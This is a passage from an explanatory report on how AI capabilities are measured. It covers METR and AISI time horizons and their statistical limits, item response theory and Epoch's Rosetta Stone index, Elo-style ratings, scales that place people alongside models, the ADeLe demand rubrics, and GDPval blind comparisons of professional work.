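METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results and a later estimate for Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon on software tasks | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
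| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR later found a mistake in its calculations, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the others do not. The mistake is much too small to explain the growth. Over the same three years, the estimates became far less precise. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower limit, compared with about four times for GPT-5 and GPT-4.

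Evaluators often summarise such results as a doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, or increasing almost threefold per year. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or almost sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

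The choice of tasks can change a model's time horizon considerably. Updating the suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to about seven without the tasks that METR has published. Memorisation might explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that a handful of optimisation tasks, which Opus 4.6 does especially well, had a large effect because the suite has so few long tasks.

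### How long people take

The same task can take equally skilled people different amounts of time. An engineer might fix a fault in 20 minutes in a program she has maintained for years, while an equally skilled contractor needs two hours, most of it spent reading unfamiliar code. Whether the job counts as within reach of an AI system with a one-hour time horizon therefore depends on whose time the evaluator uses.

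METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions as the AI system. It therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, and says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in a familiar job. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do what someone who knows the project does in a day.

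Even among people new to a task, times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, so an hour-long task might take one professional 20 minutes and another three hours. By the same estimate, the average of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. But many long tasks have no measured time. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it puts at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and has only a few human times for the six longest.

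METR also leaves out failed attempts when it averages the times. If one contractor finishes in three hours and three others give up after six, the task counts as three hours long, although most professionals would need more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. In the other direction, some of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably happened to have slow contractors or high estimates, which makes the best models' horizons look longer. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

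### Whether longer tasks are harder for machines

Both scales are based on the assumption that a task is harder for a machine if a person needs more experience or time to do it, but there are good reasons to expect exceptions. A task may need ten years' experience because it involves a fault that people rarely meet, while a model's training data may describe that fault. Training on such descriptions doesn't remove the difficulty of a task with hundreds of dependent steps, though a computer may carry out each step in seconds. AISI acknowledges that AI systems have this kind of jagged profile.

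Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then compared it with how long the task took people. Human time predicted difficulty well across the whole suite, but among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly harder for AI. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

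The time a person needs for a task predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time was a poor predictor of success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An evaluator using time horizons in a new field should therefore first check that longer tasks are harder there. One way is to use statistical models that estimate difficulty separately from length.

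If a system fails some easy tasks but completes much harder ones, its 50% horizon can come out too long. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR recalculated the model's horizons as if it had completed all of these tasks, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. This happens because the formula fits one smooth curve to all the tasks. A few failures on short tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, perhaps by more than the data justify.

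The order in which models reached AISI's experience levels gives those levels some support. Models completed a few apprentice tasks in 2023, two years before any model completed an expert task. This suggests that expert tasks are harder for AI on average, though individual expert tasks may not be. A stricter test would give a model the same token budget at all four levels and look for expert tasks that it completes more often than typical apprentice tasks.

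### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a horizon, evaluators need tasks that the system fails. AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon, because if the success curve never falls, a horizon of 20 hours fits it about as well as one of 200.

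Six successes out of six are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on similar tasks, by the formula given earlier for samples of people (1 − 0.05^(1/6)). The suite can show that Mythos Preview is very good at tasks of this length, but not whether it is nearly perfect at them or how it would do on a task that takes a week.

METR has reached the same limit. None of the tasks in its 228-task suite takes more than about 30 hours, and in May 2026 it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Estimating the times instead would save the money but lose the link to human performance that makes the scale meaningful.

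The title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), pairs fast progress with growing difficulty of measurement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks are harder to saturate than finding a hidden flag, but people have to judge the results, so scoring is no longer automatic.

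AI systems may perform much worse in ordinary work than on tidy benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. He calculated that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index, not measured directly by METR, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR also expects shorter horizons in real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can check. In METR's follow-up work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged the quality of the whole result instead of using an automatic score.

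### Why evaluators still measure human time

AISI and METR describe most of these faults themselves and still use the measure. AISI's main reason is that time horizons quantify how much a system can do without help, so governments can follow the trend and prepare. It also considers human times more objective than other measures of difficulty. Cotra, who works at METR, values the measure because it makes benchmark results intuitive. "Twelve hours of an engineer's work" means more to most readers than a score of 73%, although they can easily forget that the figure depends on the engineer and the work.

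The trend is also more reliable than the individual values. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would be the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AISI likewise found that its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

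The argument fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. For instance, METR might have given its hardest tasks to its best contractors. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. Changing the tasks has a larger effect than changing the times, since METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it expanded its suite.

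## Statistical models that place tasks, systems and people on one scale

AISI and METR decide how hard a task is before any AI system attempts it, by judging or timing the work a person would have to do. Exam designers often estimate difficulty from the results instead, so a question that most candidates get wrong counts as hard even if the examiners expected it to be easy. The same calculation also estimates each candidate's ability. In principle, it can put tasks, AI systems and people on a single scale even if the systems and people have not all taken the same test.

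### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives every candidate an ability *C* and every question (or "item") a difficulty *D*. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

*P = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))*.

When a candidate's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

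Suppose Ana scores 73% on an easy exam and Ben scores 50% on a hard one. We can't tell from their marks alone who is better, but we can compare them through a third student, Carla, who took both exams. She scored 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If we set the easy exam's difficulty at 0 and assume that all the questions in an exam are equally hard, Ana's ability is 1 and Carla's is 2. Carla's 50% on the hard exam puts its difficulty at 2. Ben also scored 50% on it, so his ability is 2, which is higher than Ana's even though his mark is lower and they never answered the same question.

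The zero on this scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the differences the same. It therefore makes no sense to call Ben twice as able as Ana, just as it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. Which steps count as equal also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critique of such scales, points out that raising your chance of outscoring someone on a maths test from 50% to 73% and then to 88% doesn't mean gaining two equal amounts of mathematical ability.

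Tests also differ in how sharply they separate candidates. A slope *α* allows for this:

*P = 1/(1 + e^(α(D − C)))*.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research organisation uses this formula in the Epoch Capabilities Index, its rating of AI models. In one example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's rating | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
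|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 rating points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing models rated close to 145, and WeirdML is better for comparing models across a wide range of ratings.

### The Rosetta Stone for benchmarks

The index is based on a method that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed to compare models that had taken different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. More than four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Models that had taken several benchmarks filled Carla's role, and the researchers left out any model that had taken three or fewer. A computer then adjusted all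 the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

To fix the units, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, OpenAI's o1-mini has 2.16 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The order of the models broadly matches users' experience, and the abilities correlate well with METR's time horizons (*R²* = 0.85).

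The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The ratings therefore depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice as much, even though every model's answers stayed the same. The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. When every model scores close to zero, the benchmark is too hard for all of them, but the scores don't measure by how much.

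A single rating per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The exceptions follow a pattern, so even language models with the same rating can have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its rating predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

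### Elo-type ratings

Chess Elo ratings use almost the same formula, with an opponent in place of the question. A player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91% of the points.

Some rating systems score tasks as well as players. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, each problem has a difficulty rating, and a contestant with the same rating has an even chance of solving it. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses these difficulty ratings to estimate a language model's rating from the problems it solves, without entering it in a contest. *AGI-Elo* (2025) applies the same idea to vision, language and physical action by treating each test case as an opponent for a model or a person.

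*AGI-Elo* aims to measure how far a system is from mastering a task, including the rare, much harder cases that an average score can hide. By the standard Elo formula, a system needs a rating about 800 points above a case's difficulty to have a 99% chance of success. A self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic perfectly may still be hundreds of points below the rating it needs for those odds on an icy road at night.

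Elo ratings are comparable only among competitors connected by games, either against each other or through shared opponents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 language models at chess. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,648, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 1,437 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,315. The 211-point lead means that Carbon can expect about 77% of the points against Astra. Carbon's rating can't be compared with a person's rating at a chess club, however, because the researchers set the weakest model's rating to zero. If that model were rated 500 on the club's scale, Carbon would be rated 2,148. Placing the models on the club's scale would require games between them and rated people.

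### Adding people to the scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to connect people and models in this way. It collected published human scores on the Rosetta Stone benchmarks, sorted the people into groups, and entered each group in the calculation as if it were a model. The last column of the table applies the formula to a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.54 and a slope of 1.

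| Group | Estimated ability | Expected score on the hypothetical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 12% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 27% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 50% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 61% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 88% |

Domain experts had the same ability as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Lab concluded that leading models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, at least on technical and scientific benchmarks.

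These results exclude eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual or physical reasoning. When the Lab included them, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

The Lab gives two reasons for this. First, ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and specialists had mostly taken the scientific ones, so data were missing for both groups. Second, nearly all the scores came from machines, so the calculation rated a benchmark as difficult if machines scored poorly on it. Suppose models do so badly on a common-sense test that its estimated difficulty is 3, and ordinary people score 95% on it. With a slope of 1, ordinary people's estimated ability is 3 + ln 19, or about 5.9. If chemists score 80% on a chemistry test with a difficulty of 2.5, their estimated ability is only about 3.9. This estimate doesn't include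 the common-sense test, which the chemists didn't take but on which they would probably also have scored 95%.

To test the first explanation, the Lab filled some of the gaps with its own guesses at the missing scores. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, although the average human's estimated ability was still too high. Missing data explains much of the problem, but the experiment can't show how much, because the people who made the guesses already expected a particular order.

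The same difficulty affects the main result, that the human groups appeared in the expected order. The Lab kept the benchmarks on which people and machines seemed to agree reasonably well about what is hard, so this order is unsurprising. The scale may still be useful for technical questions, but the order of the groups is weak evidence that it works.

One reader objected to the labels, arguing that if AI had really passed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts, these people would no longer be employable, and they plainly are. The reader thought the analysis showed only that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which was already obvious from METR's results. The Lab had itself warned that a "Domain Expert" score on a benchmark doesn't mean a model can do an expert's job.

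The objection is a little unfair to the Lab's claim, which covers only closed technical questions, but it is right about the names. Most groups had only two to four scores. The "top performer" combined two people's results: 90% on a mathematics benchmark by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 90% on GeoBench by its top player. In a later version, the Lab moved the medallist's score to the "domain expert" group. Readers told that an AI system is approaching "top performer" level probably won't realise that this standard depends on how researchers classify one mathematician.

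### Measurement invariance

To put people and machines on one scale, an evaluator needs measurement invariance, which means that a person and a machine with the same ability have the same chance of success on each item.

If all the items have the same slope, their order of difficulty must be the same for people and machines, which evaluators can check. Under the formula, any candidate is more likely to succeed on item A than on item B if and only if A has the lower difficulty. If people do better on A and machines do better on B, no set of difficulties can fit the results, because A would have to be both easier and harder than B.

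When benchmarks have different slopes, the one on which a model scores higher can depend on the model's ability. In Epoch AI's example, a model rated 140 does better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model rated 150 does better on ARC-AGI. But different slopes can't explain a case where people score above 50% on A and below 50% on B while machines do the opposite. A group scores above 50% only if its ability exceeds the difficulty, so A would have to be easier than B to fit the human scores, and harder than B to fit the machine scores.

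*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the Lab's follow-up study, reports this kind of reversal. Most people score close to 100% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and VPCT but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern.

Codeforces difficulties depend on the same condition, because they come from human results. A model's rating is reliable only if problems that are hard for people are hard for the model to about the same degree. *LiveCodeBench Pro* found that early models were much better at implementing known techniques than at making original observations, which is a reason to doubt that the condition holds. A different mix of problems could therefore raise or lower a model's rating.

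The best way to check for invariance would be to give many people and many systems the same items, estimate the item difficulties separately for each group, and compare them. Nguyen and Fithian did something similar for METR's tasks by comparing their difficulty for AI with the time people needed. Most benchmarks don't have the human data needed for this comparison.

### Evidence of a jagged profile

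The Lab's follow-up replaces the single ability with four. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the difficulty. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The table shows where the best models stood at the end of August 2026, according to six of the calculation's ten runs.

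| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody had tested the best models |

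The same models therefore rank above all the experts on one ability and below them on another. Four abilities also predicted held-out scores far better than one, which is good evidence that a single scale misses something important.

The positions of the human groups are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation gave conflicting answers until the researchers added assumptions. One assumption was that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability. This is sensible, but it means the results can't be used as evidence for the expected order of the human groups. Even with the added assumptions, four of the ten runs reached a different answer that fitted the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models were still below the average human on fluid intelligence, but close to passing every human group on agentic capabilities.

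The visual puzzles are the clearest recent example of tasks that people solve but that are hard for leading systems. Three volunteers solved practically all of VPCT. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker scored 60%, and a panel of people together solved nearly every puzzle. But such evidence goes out of date quickly. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which scored almost full marks on the newer ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, though only with the adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. When a model fails an easy puzzle, the evaluator should check whether the fault is in the model or in the software around it.

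On a test of chemistry knowledge from WMDP, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But the test rewards wide reading more than the ability to do research, and a chemist who has spent ten years on one family of compounds may know little about the rest of the subject. The researchers make the same point and note that every model since 2023 has ranked above the human groups in science.

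In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that AI systems that fell well short of a well-educated adult overall were far better than such a person at some specific tasks.

### ADeLe, step by step

In a statistical model like the Rosetta Stone, every rating depends on which other systems and benchmarks are in the data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, April 2026) by first rating the items on what they require. They call their collection of rated items ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

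1. **Describe the demands.** The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability: how unusual it is and how much work it involves.
2. **Rate the items.** GPT-4o applied every rubric to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers rated a sample of the items themselves, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.
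3. **Test the system.** For each demand, the researchers selected the items on which no other demand was higher. They then plotted the system's success rate at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve.
4. **Read off the abilities.** The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Repeating this for all 18 demands gives a profile.

On the rubric for quantitative reasoning, for example, counting the eggs in a basket is level 1, working out a 20% discount is level 2, and using calculus to find the volume of a solid is level 4. One item can have very different levels on different rubrics. In the Sally–Anne test, a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. The test is level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

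In an earlier version of the paper, from 2025, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with a simplified system that has four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2). It faces an item that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but the item needs level 4 of the second and the system has only level 2. The profile therefore predicts failure and shows which ability is too low. A single grade would be misleading, because the system's average ability of 2.25 exceeds the item's average demand of 1.25, which would suggest success.

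In this example, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. In the Lab's four-ability model it can, because the model adds the abilities together. Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the task. A good reasoner may work out a chemical fact they have forgotten, but nobody can work out a stranger's telephone number by reasoning. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark required all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

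Unlike a percentage score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% on about 3,800 items that mainly required knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3.

Ability estimates near the top of the scale are less reliable. ADeLe has few good items at level 5 or above, so the researchers had to extend the curves for the best models beyond the data. They assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the total weight in the fit. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 15 models they tested. Current models would presumably succeed on most of the hardest items, so evaluators would need harder ones to measure those models' abilities properly.

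### What the levels mean in human terms

The five knowledge rubrics follow the stages of formal education or everyday experience. Zhou and colleagues give examples for each level. Some of these appear below, with the levels for "volume", their term for the amount of work in a task.

| Level | Typical source of the knowledge | Example from natural science | People who could solve such an item | Volume: time a competent person needs |
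|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Day and night | Nearly all | 1 second to 1 minute |
| 2 | Middle school | The water cycle | 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 minutes |
| 3 | High school | Newton's laws of motion | 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 minutes |
| 4 | Undergraduate degree | Molecular orbital theory | 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 minutes |
| 5+ | Graduate study or beyond | String theory | 1 in 10,000 or fewer | More than 1,000 minutes |

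The fourth column comes from a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can solve an item at level *l*. The researchers noticed this pattern in the knowledge rubrics and used it to guide the others, so that level 4 in logical reasoning would be about as rare as level 4 in chemistry. They did not test the rule on people. It looks doubtful for some items, since far more than one adult in 100 has studied Newton's laws, although many have forgotten them.

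Based on this rule, Zhou and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal steps, so that an item at level 4 demands twice as much as one at level 2. But GPT-4o only sorted items into ordered categories, and the equal steps come from the researchers' design. Until someone measures how many people can solve items at each level, it is safer to treat the levels only as a ranking.

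A system with an ability of 4 solves about half the items at a level that roughly one person in 1,000 could manage. That does not put it ahead of 999 people in 1,000. One person might solve nearly all the items at that level in their own field and none in the others. ADeLe gives items a task level and estimates which level a system can reach, but it does not rank the system against people.

### Separating length from difficulty

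Checking 2,000 simple geography exercises would take a person days, but each one is easy. On METR's time-horizon scale, this counts as a long task, just like a research problem that takes the same time. ADeLe rates the exercises high for volume and low for reasoning. The volume rating is based on how long a fully competent and motivated person would need, regardless of difficulty.

Benchmark designers can make a test harder just by combining several easy problems. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic. The 60% still matters to an employer who needs all ten to be right, but the remedy would be to check the work rather than find a model that knows more mathematics.

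### Predicting results on new tasks

To test whether the ratings are useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict which items the model would get right. For a new item, the program used only the 18 demand levels and how easy the answer was to guess. The researchers compared it with a version of the language model LLaMA that they trained to make the same predictions from the item's full text.

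They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. Predictions from the demand levels scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks that the program had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. LLaMA was about as good on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and declined much more on new benchmarks.

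The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks. A user could therefore put some trust in a prediction that a model has a 70% chance of success, even on an unfamiliar kind of question. A model's average benchmark score gives every item the same chance of success, so it can't separate the items the model will fail from the rest.

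Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the paper is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, the best result for any model, which came from familiar tasks. AUROC isn't the percentage of predictions that are correct, and 0.75 is a fairer guide to how well the method works on a new benchmark.

These tests support the item ratings more directly than they support the ability profiles, because the program learned from each model's past results on items with similar demands and did not use the model's 18 abilities. The demand levels evidently capture much of what makes an item hard for a language model. The tests don't show whether a person could predict results equally well by comparing a profile with a list of demands.

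The items were also easier to rate and mark than most professional work. The researchers started with 21,996 items and removed any with doubtful or ambiguous answers, and any where two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. Good predictions on the remaining items don't show that the method would work for a legal brief or a treatment plan, where competent people may disagree about what counts as success.

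### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

ADeLe's ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items cover a range of levels for that ability, with a mean of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the mean is below 2 for every ability it isn't supposed to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks met both criteria for everything its designers claimed to measure.

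A benchmark based on civil service exams was presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its items varied more in the professional and social knowledge they required than in the reasoning. Performance on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended mainly on finding the right details in a long patient record. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score might get one that is good at finding those details but no better than its rivals at the calculations.

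Differences in demands can also explain results that seem to conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, took four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low demands for reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Higher demands for reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
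| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Very high demands for reasoning |

The model's abilities in the three main types of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item needs level 2 at most, and a typical OlymMATH Hard item needs about level 4 or 5, so the model's scores on the two benchmarks are what one would expect from the same moderately strong reasoner. A researcher who looked at only one of these scores could conclude that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on the benchmark.

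The criteria are stricter than some purposes require. A benchmark containing only level-4 logic problems would fail the sensitivity test because its items don't vary, but it could be an excellent way to find out whether a model has reached level 4. The researchers also had to translate designers' claims into their own terms. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, supposedly measures "critical thinking", "problem-solving" and "analytical skills", and translating those terms differently might have changed the verdict.

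Bean and colleagues examined how designers described and justified their benchmarks, and found that many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Zhou and colleagues examined the items. The two approaches can find different faults. A benchmark may define reasoning carefully and still consist mostly of questions about facts, or it may have well-chosen items and no explanation of what they are for.

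### A profile instead of a grade

The single rating that Rosetta Stone gives each model predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, so it is practical for tracking progress or comparing two language models in general. It is much less suitable for comparing models with people, whose strengths follow a different pattern, or for deciding whether a model can do a particular job.

For these decisions, a profile should replace the single grade. An employer could rate a sample of the work with the same rubrics and look for demands that exceed the model's abilities. The answer would still be simple, such as "suitable except where the work needs specialist legal knowledge", but it would depend on the job as well as the model.

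The employer would also need to leave a margin, because a model's ability is the demand level at which it fails half the time. Suppose each extra level of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5 (a slope of 1.5). A 95% chance of success then requires an ability about two levels above the demand (ln 19/1.5 ≈ 1.96). A model with an ability of 5 in natural science, which sounds like graduate level, would have that chance only on high-school questions. Steeper curves would need a smaller margin, so the profile should include the curves.

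A profile cannot yet replace a novice-to-expert rank, because Zhou and colleagues gave their items to 15 language models but not to a sample of people. Nobody knows what the profile of a typical nurse, lawyer or doctoral student would look like, though it would probably be uneven too. Testing such people on the same items would show how uneven their profiles are, and whether ADeLe's levels put items in the same order of difficulty for people as for machines.

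## Judgements of professional work and trials with users

A legal brief or a sales presentation has no single correct answer, so a program can't mark it the way it checks a hidden flag. Evaluators can instead ask professionals to compare a system's work with a person's without knowing which is which, as Yu and colleagues did with MYCIN's prescriptions in 1979. Evaluators can also measure what beginners achieve with a system's help.

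### GDPval

OpenAI used blind comparison to test AI models on work from 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 1,320 tasks from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a finished piece of work by a person. In one, a sound technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

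OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for the main results. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders from the relevant occupation compared each attempt with the human's work, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its work, and OpenAI usually adds ties to this figure.

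The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI did not report this measure for its next two major launches. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* include neither measure. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the test can't reliably rank these three.

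Artificial Analysis anchors its scale by giving another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. By the standard Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. Like the chess ratings of language models, this scale has no link to human results, so it can't support a grade such as "expert". An earlier version used human work as its anchor, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

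### How far the judges can be trusted

Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Such disagreement is normal for professional work, and it matters less for an average over 1,980 comparisons than for a verdict on a single task.

A bias that graders share is a bigger problem, because averaging doesn't remove it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders could sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders who dislike AI could have marked such work down.

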